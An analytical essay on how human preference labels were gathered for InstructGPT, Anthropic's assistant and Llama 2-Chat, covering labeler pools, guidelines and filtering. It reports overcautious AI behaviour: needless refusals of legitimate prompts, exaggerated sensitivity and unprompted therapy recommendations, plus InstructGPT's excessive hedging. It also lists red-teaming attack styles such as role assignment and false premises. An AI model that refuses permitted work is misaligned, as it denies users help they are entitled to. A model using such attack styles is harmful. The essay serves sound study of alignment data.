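The effective number measures how well individual habits average out. Suppose workers differ in how often they pick the longer of two otherwise equal answers, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If a dataset has an effective number of 31, its average would typically differ from that of the wider pool of workers by 10/√31, or about 1.8 points. Someone who treated 100,000 comparisons as independent would expect a random error of only about 0.16 points. Collecting another 100,000 from the same people would reduce that estimate but not the 1.8-point difference.

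Concentration alone would probably not distort the overall average much, since the error is only 1.8 points. The problem is worse for particular topics, because Anthropic's workers chose what to talk about and a few of them may have written most of the conversations about, say, poetry or taxes. With only three equally active workers on a topic, the typical error in this example is nearly 6 points.

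A reward model cannot distinguish such a habit from a widely shared preference, because its training loss includes the prompt and the two answers but not who chose between them. If one worker who likes bulleted lists wrote most of the conversations about cooking, the model will learn to score cooking advice higher when it is in bulleted lists. Testing the model on held-out comparisons from the same workers will not reveal the mistake, since those comparisons reflect the same taste. Developers can test it on comparisons from labelers who contributed nothing to its training, as OpenAI did.

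So far, the calculation has assumed that workers' habits are unrelated. If their habits have a pairwise correlation of γ, the effective number becomes

1 / (γ + (1 − γ)Σw²)

Nobody has published the correlation for these workers, but if it were 0.1, for example, Anthropic's limit of 31 would fall to about 8. Hiring more workers from the same pool could not raise it above 10, so a company would do better to hire from several pools.

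### Meta's unnamed vendors

Meta collected far more comparisons than the other two companies, and must have needed many more hours of labor. Touvron and colleagues do not report how long a comparison took, so the total can only be estimated roughly. If each of the 1,418,091 comparisons took five minutes, including writing the prompt, the total would be about 118,000 hours, or 59 years of full-time work. Touvron and colleagues describe developing Llama 2-Chat over several months. Finishing that labeling in half a year would have taken around 120 people working full-time.

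The Llama 2 paper doesn't name the labeling vendors or report how many labelers worked on the project, where they lived, what they earned or how the work was divided among them. Meta later made a major deal for Scale AI, which *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists as an acquisition, but this doesn't establish that Scale AI supplied the labelers for Llama 2.

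In the Llama 2 paper, Touvron and colleagues observed that a model could turn out much better or worse depending on which platform or vendor had supplied its data, and concluded that developers should check data even when they buy it from a vendor. They were discussing supervised fine-tuning, for which labelers wrote both prompts and answers. Meta collected 27,540 of these examples, and its results improved when it used them in place of millions of examples from third-party datasets. The observation does not cover the comparisons, which may also have differed between vendors.

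When large batches of work from different vendors lead to different models, this suggests that labelers at the same vendor can share mistakes or habits. If every vendor's labelers were equally skilled and made only unrelated mistakes, the models should be similar. A vendor's labelers often have the same trainers and managers, and most may come from one region. If a trainer tells everyone to open with a compliment or to write at least three paragraphs, the habit will appear throughout that vendor's work.

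But one vendor's labelers may instead have been more careless, making random errors that made the data less useful without biasing it. Vendors might also have received different kinds of tasks or delivered different amounts of data. Touvron and colleagues give no figures for the difference and no breakdown by vendor, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

Two vendors could label the same comparison pairs under the same guidelines, which would be a fairly easy way to test whether labelers at the same vendor tend to make the same errors. Suppose every labeler is wrong 20% of the time, and errors have a correlation of 0.3 within a vendor and none between vendors. At either vendor, two labelers would then agree on about 78% of pairs, while two from different vendors would agree on 68%.

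Carelessness produces a different pattern of agreement. Suppose all errors are independent, but vendor A's labelers are wrong 10% of the time and vendor B's 30%. Two labelers from A would agree 82% of the time, two from B 58%, and one from each 66%. Vendor B's labelers would agree more with A's labelers than with each other, which would not happen if their main problem were a shared habit. Meta published no such comparison. OpenAI, which also used two sources of labelers, did not report agreement separately for Upwork and Scale AI.

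### What developers disclose now

Developers have not become more open about their labelers since these papers came out. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, by Wan and colleagues, 13 companies averaged about 41 points, down from 58 the year before. The comparison is imperfect because 55 of the indicators were new and others were stricter.

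Three of the indicators concern data that a company pays people to create:

- the five largest sources of new human-generated data
- the instructions given to the people who produced it
- how the company compensates these workers, where they are located and what labor protections they have

The three indicators on human-generated data belong to a group of 12 on data acquisition, which also covers web crawling, licensed data and other sources. IBM met all 12 for its Granite 3.3 model, while Meta met four for Llama 4, Anthropic three for Claude 4 and OpenAI one for o3. OpenAI therefore met at most one of the three indicators on human-generated data, although in 2022 it had published excerpts from its instructions to labelers and a survey of their nationalities.

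The indicators also leave out much of the information needed to look for shared errors. A company could meet all three without revealing how many labelers it had, how it selected them, how often they agreed or whether a few of them did most of the labeling.

Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, which contains Meta's answers for the index, lists the sources of Llama 4's training data as public datasets, web crawling, licensed data and data from Meta's own products. It does not list paid labelers. Meta may still have been using them, but the omission makes the Llama 2 paper, despite its gaps, more informative about labeling.

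The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Anthropic submitted one in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers compiled its 2025 report from public information. Bommasani (2025), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, reports that even in 2024 most or all developers remained opaque about data labor, although they disclosed a good deal of new information on other subjects.

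Models that anyone can download are not necessarily better documented. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. The analysis did not focus on labelers, but without that information outsiders have little chance of learning who the labelers were.

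Wan and colleagues think that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from discussing their training data. They also point out that IBM disclosed everything in this part of the index, so secrecy is at least partly a choice. But copyright seems a poor reason to withhold the number of labelers or the country they live in. Competition is more plausible, since a company that has found a good vendor may not want its rivals to hire the same people.

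A May 2025 study by the human rights organization Equidem, summarized by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, examined the working conditions of 116 data workers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines, but not the accuracy of their labels. The workers included content moderators and data labelers, and some worked for outsourcing firms that served Meta or OpenAI. Equidem found that workers faced "constant exposure" to traumatic content without adequate health protections. This is a much bleaker account than OpenAI's 2022 survey, in which all 19 respondents said they were glad to have done the work, but the two groups had different jobs and employers.

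## The written guidelines and the researchers' advice during the work

Labelers start with their own ideas of what makes a good answer, and guidelines replace some of those ideas with the company's. This makes the labels more consistent, but if the guidelines are wrong about something, everyone who follows them will repeat the mistake. OpenAI wrote detailed rules for ranking answers. Anthropic said it let workers use their own intuitions, but it gave them more advice than that suggests. Meta wrote one set of guidelines for helpfulness and another for safety.

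### OpenAI's rules for the final evaluations

Ouyang and colleagues print an excerpt from the instructions for their final evaluations, in which labelers judged the finished models. In it, the researchers explain what they mean by "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless", and tell labelers to make sure that answers are all three.

- A helpful answer follows the user's intention and helps with the task. It is clear, doesn't ramble, and addresses the question the user meant to ask, even if the user worded it badly. It doesn't assume that "football" means American football. If the user wants a polite reply to an email, it doesn't invent the news that the user can't come.
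- A truthful answer is accurate and doesn't mislead. A summary adds nothing that is missing from the source text. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should correct the premise, so "It's not totally clear" would be a bad reply.
- A harmless answer doesn't cause physical, psychological or social harm to people, or damage property, the environment or institutions that people's wellbeing depends on. Abusive language, bad real-world advice and the promotion of illegal activity count as harmful, and so does sexual or violent content that the user didn't ask for.

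These aims can conflict, so the excerpt includes a rule for trade-offs. In most cases, labelers should rank a more truthful and harmless answer above a more helpful one. The exception is when one answer is much more helpful, is only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task is not in a high-stakes area such as medical advice, legal advice or loan applications. Suppose a user wants a summary of a film, and one answer is complete but misspells a minor character's name, while the other is accurate but leaves out the ending. Labelers should rank the complete answer higher. If the text is instead a leaflet about a prescription drug and the complete answer misspells an ingredient, they should rank the accurate but incomplete answer higher.

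When two answers are about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, labelers should give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the end user, or mark a tie if they can't tell. For borderline cases, they should ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them with the task.

All 19 respondents to the survey of labelers agreed that it was clear what they were supposed to do, 11 of them strongly. But OpenAI's labelers disagreed with one another on more than a quarter of comparisons. The instructions name the criteria and rank them, but labelers had to judge largely for themselves what counted as "much more helpful" or "slightly less truthful".

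The customer-assistant test could bias many of these individual judgments in the same direction. About 46% of the customer prompts in the reward model's dataset asked for a piece of writing, such as a story, and only 8% were chat. Someone who wants a frightening story may not want the version a customer assistant would write. If labelers pictured a courteous employee whenever they were unsure, they would tend to favor safe, bland writing, and adding more labelers would not correct that. This is only an inference from the test's wording, since Ouyang and colleagues did not measure how often labelers relied on the test or what they chose when they did.

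### Different priorities for the training data

The printed rules did not apply to the labels that trained InstructGPT, for which labelers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues explain that OpenAI put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations because these were what they really cared about.

OpenAI's researchers had practical reasons for the difference. A model that puts safety first has to refuse some requests, and OpenAI's customers would probably have needed a way to adjust what it refused, because their products carried different levels of risk. The researchers also worried that the model would learn to refuse innocent requests. They left these problems for later work and allowed InstructGPT to produce harmful or dishonest text if a user asked for it.

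The priorities in the printed trade-off rule are therefore the reverse of those used for the training labels. Under the training instructions, a labeler could reasonably choose a useful answer with a few false details over a duller, accurate one. That choice would be correct under the training criterion but a mistake by the standard of the final evaluations, and other labelers following the same instructions would tend to make it too. OpenAI's researchers knew about this and accepted it.

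It is harder to tell how labels that put helpfulness first affected the model. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when the result could be harmful. When told to be as biased and offensive as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. The labels could have caused this, but so could any training that makes a model better at following instructions. A second model trained on labels with the priorities reversed would help separate the two explanations, but OpenAI did not report such a model.

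In the final evaluations, labelers were now supposed to put truth and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. They still preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to the largest GPT-3 model's 85% of the time. The order of priorities apparently made little difference for most pairs of answers, probably because GPT-3 often failed to do the task at all. The order matters when helpfulness and truth conflict, and an overall win rate is weak evidence about those cases.

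OpenAI also changed its instructions during the project, rewriting passages that were confusing or inconsistent. At first, labelers judged whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but the researchers dropped this question because it made labelers speculate about how customers would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions that didn't require such guesses, such as whether an answer denigrates a protected class. Labelers' guesses about a customer's plans might have been wrong in different ways, or they might all have been too suspicious.

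### What Anthropic told its workers

Bai and colleagues write that they mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and did not aim to define the words. They hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd, which works less well if most workers misunderstand the words in the same way.

When workers opened the chat interface, a pop-up showed basic instructions and, for the helpfulness task, linked to a page of more detailed ones. This page advised workers to ask themselves whether an answer was a thoughtful, honest and reasonable attempt to help, as a friend or an expert would. It said that someone with a personal problem might need empathy, while someone with a practical question would usually want a short answer. It also said that the assistant should always be polite and friendly, and should refuse highly inappropriate requests.

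The most emphatic advice was about made-up information. The model had no internet access and often invented facts, websites and statistics, so the researchers told workers to be very suspicious of links and strong factual claims. Workers were never to reward the model for pretending to look something up, consult a colleague or own pets. They were to reward suitable humility, especially on important or sensitive questions, where the assistant should also encourage users to consult an expert.

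The page illustrated this with sample answers. In one example, a user asks what it costs to fly from Dallas to Atlanta. An answer that gives an exact price is "terrible", because the model could not know it. It is good if the model says only that it can't search the internet and so can't help. In the best answer, the model explains that it has no live information, recommends a search engine, and estimates the fare at a few hundred dollars.

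In the instructions, the researchers praise this last answer as correct and appropriately humble. But the answer bases its estimate on a distance of about 2,000 miles, and Dallas and Atlanta are a little over 700 miles apart. The researchers missed this error on a page that warned against false figures. One wrong distance probably didn't harm the data, but it suggests that researchers can miss the same errors as labelers when an answer is modest and well written, and labelers who copy the researchers' standards will not catch those errors.

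It is unclear how much the page influenced workers. Bai and colleagues told workers that lying isn't helpful but write that they did not expect much fact-checking, whereas the page includes an instruction to fact-check specific claims. Workers had to click a link to read the page, and those paid by the task lost time by reading it. Whether or not they read it, workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work.

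Partway through the project, Anthropic also sent its select workers a Slack message with ideas for more advanced conversations. Many of these were only suggestions for what to ask the model to do, such as rewriting a text in another style or answering questions about a long document. Others affected how workers should judge the answers, such as the advice to encourage the model to admit that it is an AI.

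The message also broadened the meaning of "harmful". It suggested that red-teamers ask for important information and count factual errors, or at least confident ones, as harmful. They could also ask nonsensical questions, such as why one should add machine screws to pasta, in the hope that the model would learn to contradict them. Workers who had joined earlier, or who were not on Slack, may have thought of harm mainly as offensive or dangerous text. If so, two careful workers could have labeled the same pair of answers differently because they defined harm differently, and a preference model trained on their labels would learn a blend of the two definitions.

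### Meta's guidelines for helpfulness and safety

Meta gave labelers separate tasks for helpfulness and safety. Touvron and colleagues define helpfulness as how well an answer fulfills the user's request and provides the information the user wanted, and safety as whether the answer is unsafe under Meta's guidelines. They note that detailed instructions for making a bomb could be helpful by this definition but would be unsafe. Separating the tasks meant that labelers didn't have to weigh one goal against the other, and that Meta could give more specific guidance for each.

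For the safety task, labelers wrote prompts they thought might draw out an unsafe answer. The guidelines organized these prompts by risk and by style of attack. The risks were criminal activities, hateful or harmful activities such as defamation and self-harm, and unqualified advice on subjects like medicine or finance. The styles of attack included manipulating the model psychologically, building a false premise into the question, misspelling words, using metaphors, assigning the model a role, and writing in another language. Labelers then chose the safest answer according to the guidelines.

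The guidelines also describe a good answer to a risky prompt as one that first addresses any immediate safety concern, then explains the risks to the user, and finally adds further information if possible. Meta revised the guidelines repeatedly as it identified new risks.

Before collecting safety comparisons, Meta had labelers write a few thousand safe answers as examples for Llama 2-Chat. Touvron and colleagues observed that the model soon learned to address safety concerns, explain why a topic might be sensitive and provide additional helpful information, often in more detail than the average labeler. These are nearly the same steps as in the guidelines. The model learned them from answers that labelers had written, so this doesn't show how strongly guidelines influence a model through comparisons.

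Touvron and colleagues caution that the content standards used in Meta's safety evaluations were probably biased in favor of Llama 2-Chat. A model trained to satisfy a set of rules will do well when people judge it by similar rules, even if the rules are too strict or too lax. OpenAI changed the priorities in its instructions before the final evaluations, which made its test a little more independent of the training, although OpenAI wrote both sets of instructions.

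The companies' instructions can lead to opposite choices about the same two answers. Touvron and colleagues print two answers to a request for a scam email that asks for $10,000. An early version of Llama 2-Chat wrote the email, while a later version refused. Going by the published descriptions, a labeler should have chosen as follows:

| Instructions | Answer to choose |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, training data | The email |
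| OpenAI, final evaluations | The refusal |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | The refusal |
| Anthropic, red-teaming | The email, as the more harmful answer |
| Meta, helpfulness | The email |
| Meta, safety | The refusal |

A careful labeler could make any of these choices. In training, Anthropic treats the less harmful answer as the better one, so its red-teaming label ends up favoring the refusal. The other differences remain and matter to anyone who combines datasets. Meta also trained its helpfulness reward model on some safety comparisons and outside data, so the model may have been given conflicting labels for similar requests. Such conflicts were probably uncommon, because people doing the helpfulness task had little reason to ask for scams.

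### How one answer can change many labels

OpenAI's researchers answered labelers' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Anthropic's researchers talked with the select workers on Slack every day, announcing new tasks, giving guidance and discussing difficult cases with the whole group. Their advice, like the vetting, probably influenced the helpfulness data more than the harmlessness data.

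A researcher's answer in a shared chat room reaches every labeler at once. Suppose labelers often have to choose between a response that guesses what a user's vague question means and one that asks for clarification. At first, 60% of labelers prefer the request for clarification. Then a labeler asks about it in the chat room, a researcher replies that a reasonable guess is better, and 95% of labelers choose the guess from then on.

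Under OpenAI's loss function, the best-fitting difference between the two answers' scores is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of labelers who prefer the first answer. The clarifying question leads by about 0.4 points before the researcher's reply, but the guess leads by about 2.9 in labels collected afterward. If 2% of OpenAI's 33,207 training prompts were vague in this way, the reply could affect the rankings for up to about 660 of them, depending on how many were still unranked. Two labelers would agree on such pairs about 90% of the time, up from 52%, whether the researcher was right or wrong.

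Advice can make the labels more accurate overall but make the reward model worse on some questions. In a hypothetical set of 20 recurring questions of this kind, 70% of labelers answer each one correctly without advice, so the reward model learns to favor the right answer on all 20. With advice, the researchers give the right answer on 18 questions and the wrong answer on two, and 95% of labelers follow it. The share of correct labels rises from 70% to 86%, but the reward model now favors the wrong answer on two questions.

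Without advice, though, the majority of labelers would probably be wrong about some questions. If the majority would have been wrong about five of the 20, then two mistakes are an improvement. Whether advice helps depends on how often the researchers are wrong compared with the majority of unadvised labelers, and none of the three papers measures either rate.

A company could test whether the researchers' advice changes labelers' choices by leaving a few labelers out of the channel and having them judge the same pairs. If their choices differ from everyone else's on some kind of question, the researchers can look at that kind of question again. It would also help to record when each piece of advice went out. The InstructGPT paper includes none of the answers given in the chat room, and Anthropic's paper includes only the Slack message described above, so outsiders cannot match changes in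 the labels to particular advice.

### An instruction that may have made InstructGPT hedge

Ouyang and colleagues report one case in which they thought an instruction had caused unwanted behavior. InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a question had a fairly clear answer. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately because there were too many factors. It then listed several possible outcomes, including that the cannonball would obliterate the pumpkin.

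The researchers suspected that they had partly caused this hedging by instructing labelers to reward epistemic humility, which means admitting what one doesn't know. Labelers may have rewarded hedging in general, and the reward model may have learned to score it highly. Reinforcement learning would then have trained the model to hedge more. If this is right, the labelers shared an error that came from a sensible instruction, since humility is useful when a question is hard but unhelpful when the answer is obvious.

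The researchers did not test this suspicion. The excerpt from the final evaluations contains no instruction to reward humility, and it includes a warning against vagueness in its Hillary Clinton example. Hedging could also have other causes. A labeler who doesn't know which of two answers is right may choose the one that commits to less. Hedged answers also tend to be longer, and labelers may like longer answers. Or the model may have learned to hedge from answers that labelers wrote, before the researchers used any comparisons in training.

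Researchers could test this suspicion by having two groups of labelers rank the same answers, giving only one group the instruction to reward humility. They could then train a reward model on each group's rankings and compare how the two models score direct and hedged answers to easy questions. They could also check how much the language model hedged before reinforcement learning. If it already hedged just as much, the labelers' comparisons would be a less likely cause.

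The effect of such an instruction is hard to predict. Anthropic's detailed instructions also recommended humility, yet its preference model made some mistakes in the opposite direction. On a set of test comparisons that the researchers had written earlier, it was confidently wrong about three pairs, each time preferring a polished but misleading answer to one that admitted ignorance. Bai and colleagues note that a person wrote the polished answer in the worst case, while the preference model had learned only from text written by models, which may explain why it was so wrong. Anthropic's flight example did show workers that a humble answer with a useful estimate is better than one that simply gives up, which may have discouraged the kind of hedging that bothered OpenAI.

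Meta also studied another kind of excessive caution, in which a model refuses legitimate requests because of irrelevant safety concerns. Its researchers trained six versions of a model with different amounts of safety data, from none to about 100,000 samples, and found that these refusals became more common as they added data. Even with all of it, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 prompts that the researchers had designed to sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a kind of candy. The experiment links the safety data to overcautious behavior, but it does not show that the guidelines were at fault, because Meta varied the amount of data and not the instructions behind it.

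### When a shared standard is a mistake

The problems that arise without detailed guidelines are an argument for having them. Ghafouri and colleagues review decades of behavioral research which found that people often answer without having a real opinion, make up preferences on the spot from contextual cues, and understand the same question in different ways. If two labelers mean different things by "helpful", their labels will conflict even when both read carefully. People who rely on intuition can also make the same mistakes as each other. Anthropic's American workers could all have assumed that a user asking about Mother's Day meant the American one, without any guideline telling them so.

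On this view, a shared standard is an error only where it departs from what users want. Many of the published rules match what users want, and some could correct errors that labelers might otherwise share. OpenAI's warning about "football" could correct a mistake that labelers from one country might all make. The rule against rambling counters a preference for long answers, and Anthropic's warnings about invented statistics help users who can't check the statistics themselves.

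Coyne thinks OpenAI's labelers were there to extend the researchers' judgments. If that is the labelers' role, they are not making a mistake when they follow a company's stated preference for short answers, although the company may have misjudged its customers.

However, it would be better to judge guidelines on harmful requests by whether they serve users within limits that other affected people could reasonably insist on. What users want is too narrow a test. Someone who asks for a scam email wants it, but a guideline that favors refusing is still right because the scam would hurt other people.

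Some of the published material does less well even by this broader test. Touvron and colleagues print an example of a safety answer written by a labeler. The user asks to be brutally roasted, with swearing. The labeler declines, says that hurting someone's feelings on purpose is never acceptable, and suggests constructive feedback instead. The only target would have been the user, who asked for the insults. Meta may have had good reasons to keep its chatbot from swearing at people, including users in distress. But many users would find this answer preachy, and if the guidelines led a lot of labelers to write or choose such answers, the model would become preachy too.

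OpenAI's decision to put helpfulness first in training has the opposite weakness, because it gives less weight to people whom the answer might harm than to the person making the request. It can also fail users who can't tell that a helpful-looking answer is false.

A rule can also become outdated. Anthropic was right to tell workers to distrust links from a model that couldn't use the internet, but for an assistant that can search the web, a link to a source may be the most useful part of an answer. The comparisons Anthropic released reflect the old rule to the extent that workers followed it, so a developer who trains a newer assistant on them could teach it to avoid useful links.

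### Experiments and recent practice

Ouyang and colleagues called for more research on how instructions affect labels and, through them, a model's behavior. Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) studied the effect on labels in *Common Law Annotations*. They had six pairs of researchers write guidelines for rating how appropriate, informative and humanlike a chatbot's replies were. Every pair started from the same one-sentence definitions of these qualities. The two researchers in each pair rated replies separately on a five-point scale, discussed their disagreements and then wrote guidelines for others to use.

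The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa, which discounts matches expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Two of the pairs repeatedly rated the same 50 replies, with discussions in between, until their average kappa reached 0.7. The other four pairs rated new replies after each discussion, and none reached that level.

The pairs ended up with quite different rules. To judge how much information a reply contained, one pair looked at how specific it was, while another counted its sentences and considered whether it was correct. A long, accurate but vague reply would do badly under the first rule and well under the second. Two pairs judged how humanlike a reply was without considering the preceding conversation, so they could give a high rating to a reply that merely repeated the other speaker's words, which two other pairs would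 have marked down.

Lee and colleagues then had MTurk workers rate 400 replies using the guidelines. For the four pairs that didn't repeat items, the average kappa between workers was:

| Quality | Same guidelines | Different guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Information | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Humanlikeness | 0.37 | 0.22 |

Workers with the same guidelines agreed more on average, especially about information and humanlikeness. One exception was appropriateness, where workers using two different sets of guidelines agreed with each other more (a kappa of 0.57) than workers within either group did. People probably already have a similar idea of an appropriate reply, so guidelines make less difference.

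Workers in the experiment first had to agree with the researchers whose guidelines they would use, so part of the difference could come from selection rather than the wording of the guidelines. The workers also rated single replies instead of comparing two, and nobody trained a model on the results. Still, the experiment shows that researchers can start from the same definitions, work toward agreement in good faith, and produce conflicting standards. Lee and colleagues therefore warn against treating high agreement as proof that labels measure what they should.

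Recent projects have differed widely in how much they prescribe to labelers. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used 16 labelers to compare pairs of research reports written by AI. They first had to match at least 80% of the researchers' gold labels on 20 practice pairs and discuss the results with a lead labeler. But the guidelines set no fixed weights for the criteria, because the researchers wanted to learn how people trade them off. OpenAI, by contrast, specified much of the weighting in its rule for final evaluations.

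*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) asked 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to follow their own opinions and gave them no outside standard to apply. This makes sense for a dataset meant to capture how people's values differ, but it would be a poor way to find out which of two answers about a drug is correct, since most people would be guessing.

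Other researchers reuse existing guidelines. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) adapted Anthropic's instructions for a study in which participants compared answers while software tracked their mouse movements to see what they were reading. The study used only helpfulness comparisons because pilot participants had found those instructions more intuitive. Reusing guidelines makes it easier to compare new labels with old ones, but any mistake in the guidelines carries over to the new labelers, and the agreement between the two groups may look like independent confirmation.

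## How comparisons were collected, scored and filtered

Several steps between a labeler's choice and the reward model could multiply a mistake or remove it. OpenAI and Anthropic threw away many close calls, in which a labeler barely preferred one answer to the other, while Meta kept them.

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant | Llama 2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the prompt | Mostly customers | The labeler | The labeler |
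| Answers per task | 4 to 9 | 2 at each turn | 2 at a time |
| What the labeler recorded | A score for each answer, then a ranking | A choice and its strength | A choice and its strength, plus safety labels in the safety task |
| Close calls | Ties dropped | Choices of the weakest strength dropped | Kept |

### One ranking, up to 36 pairs

An InstructGPT labeler usually started with a prompt that a customer had typed into OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out its models. To keep the prompts varied, the researchers removed prompts that shared a long opening passage with another and took at most about 200 from any one organization. OpenAI told labelers to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear and, in general, if it required expertise they lacked.

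The labeler first judged each answer by itself, giving it a quality score from 1 to 7 and answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether it gave harmful advice. The labeler then ranked all the answers from best to worst. OpenAI encouraged ties between answers of similar quality and left the tied pairs out of training. For example, if a labeler sorted nine answers into three tied groups of three, 9 of the 36 pairs would be ties and 27 would remain.

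Ranking is efficient because a labeler who reads nine answers can produce up to 36 pairs. But the pairs depend on each other, so one mistake can affect several of them. If a labeler puts the worst of nine answers first, all eight pairs that include it are wrong. Swapping the best and worst answers would reverse 15 pairs.

If a labeler ranks one of K answers d places too high or too low, that reverses d pairs. At worst, it reverses K − 1 of the K(K−1)/2 pairs, a share of 2/K, or 22% for nine answers and 50% for four. OpenAI's loss divides by the number of pairs in a ranking, so the share matters more than the number of reversed pairs, and a badly misplaced answer does more damage in a short ranking. Ouyang and colleagues had most items labeled only once to save money, so there was usually no second ranking that could have exposed the mistake.

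If the labeler misplaced the answer at random, the error will average out over many prompts, though more slowly than the number of pairs suggests. The 36 pairs in a ranking of nine answers come from only nine judgments of quality, so they are far from independent. If the misplaced answer is more like the fluent but false etymology of "gaol", most labelers would rank it near the top, above every honest answer.

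Rankings also make careless work harder to spot. A labeler who compares answers two at a time might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which would show that at least one of those choices was doubtful. A labeler who ranks all three has to put them in one order, so this inconsistency cannot appear. The researchers could instead have looked for answers that a labeler scored lower than another but ranked higher. Ouyang and colleagues do not report such a check.

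The dependence between pairs also caused the overfitting mentioned earlier. In the shuffled dataset, an answer from a ranking of nine appeared in up to eight separate pairs, so the reward model trained on it up to eight times in a single pass. Keeping each ranking's pairs together solved this. The model processed each answer only once, which took much less computing power, and it predicted choices on held-out prompts much better. Grouping the pairs did not correct any labels, though, so eight wrong pairs processed together still push the scores in the wrong direction.

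### Conversations that continue from the chosen answer

Anthropic's labelers wrote their own messages, so they did not have to guess what someone else had wanted. At each turn they picked between two answers, which came from the same model or from two different ones, and the conversation continued from the answer they picked.

A wrong choice can therefore affect later comparisons. If a labeler accepts a false etymology of "gaol" and asks a follow-up question, the false answer is part of the conversation when the model writes the next two responses. Both may build on the mistake, leaving the labeler no correct answer to choose. Conversations typically had only about four comparisons, which limits how far an error can spread.

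Labelers used a row of buttons to show how strongly they preferred one answer. The detailed instructions advised them to press a button near the middle if the answers were equally good or bad, and especially if both had serious problems, to avoid teaching the AI bad behavior. Bai and colleagues then discarded every comparison marked with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally.

Labelers make more mistakes when they can hardly tell two answers apart, so discarding close calls should remove many random errors. Suppose a quarter of all comparisons are close calls, and labelers are wrong on 40% of those and on 10% of the rest. Discarding the close calls would lower the overall error rate from 17.5% to 10%.

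This kind of filter doesn't remove mistakes that labelers don't notice. Someone who believes the false etymology has no reason to press a middle button. If half of the errors on the clearer pairs are unnoticed mistakes, and none of those on the close calls are, then discarding the close calls raises the share of unnoticed mistakes among all errors from about 21% to 50%. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's ties. The remaining data has fewer errors, but a larger share of them are errors that additional labels won't fix.

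During the online phase, Anthropic also let its Upwork workers edit one of the two answers. It then replaced the worker's choice with a comparison between the edited answer and the original, and assumed that the edited one was better. This affected less than 10% of the online data, or fewer than about 2,200 comparisons. Editing can give the preference model an example of a better answer than either model produced. But if a worker only polishes the wording of a false answer, the comparison trains the preference model to favor better wording without training it to favor accuracy.

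### Why red-teamers chose the worse answer

Anthropic's red-teamers picked the more harmful answer because the researchers wanted them to be able to trick and exploit the model fully. Continuing from the worse answer could make the conversation more harmful at each turn, which helped the researchers find out what the model might do. A later Anthropic paper, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), describes the red-teaming in more detail and was released with a dataset of 38,961 attacks. The harmful answers in the dataset ranged from offensive language to subtler, non-violent unethical content.

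The rule was less useful for training. If a red-teamer asks for help planning a bank robbery and the model offers a refusal and a rough plan, the red-teamer picks the plan as the more harmful answer, and the preference model learns to score the refusal higher. But the conversation continues from the plan. When the red-teamer then asks which day would be best, the model has already agreed to help and may well offer two harmful answers. The preference model can learn which is worse, but it gets no example of a good answer.

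Bai and colleagues concluded that their models never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful request might look like after the first turn. They had hoped for a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it. Red-teamers who followed the rule correctly all left the same gap in the data, so more comparisons under that rule would not have filled it.

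The researchers connected this gap to a problem in their early RLHF models, many of which gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive. For instance, these models would recommend therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues believe they optimized these models too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. The two goals conflict so strongly that a preference model trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. Harmlessness is also easier to learn, since a model can probably get a very good score by recognizing harmful requests and replying with something like "I can't answer that." In one training run, the model's harmlessness scores rose to the upper end of the range in the comparisons, while its helpfulness scores stayed well within the usual range.

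Red-teamers who kept choosing the worse answer were unlikely to produce examples of very good answers to harmful requests, and collecting more of those examples would have been the usual solution. The researchers partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

This explanation is plausible, but Bai and colleagues did not test the choice rule separately by training a second model on data from red-teamers who chose the better answer. The helpfulness instructions may also have contributed, because they told workers the assistant should encourage users to seek expert advice on sensitive questions.

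For future work, Bai and colleagues recommend having labelers choose the better answer. But when they tried this, some workers found it confusing to provoke harmful behavior and then pick the least harmful answer, which often led to errors. Workers probably tend to err by marking the harmful answer as better, since someone who has spent ten minutes trying to get a harmful answer may choose it out of habit when it appears. The researchers suggest that clearer instructions might help. A company could also have one person provoke the answers and another judge them.

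### Meta's weekly batches and the growing number of near-ties

In Meta's safety task, the annotator who wrote a provocative prompt also chose the safest answer to it. Touvron and colleagues do not report whether having both roles confused any annotators.

For both helpfulness and safety, the researchers varied the version of the model and the temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. They had labelers compare two answers instead of ranking many because this let them collect more varied prompts for the same amount of work.

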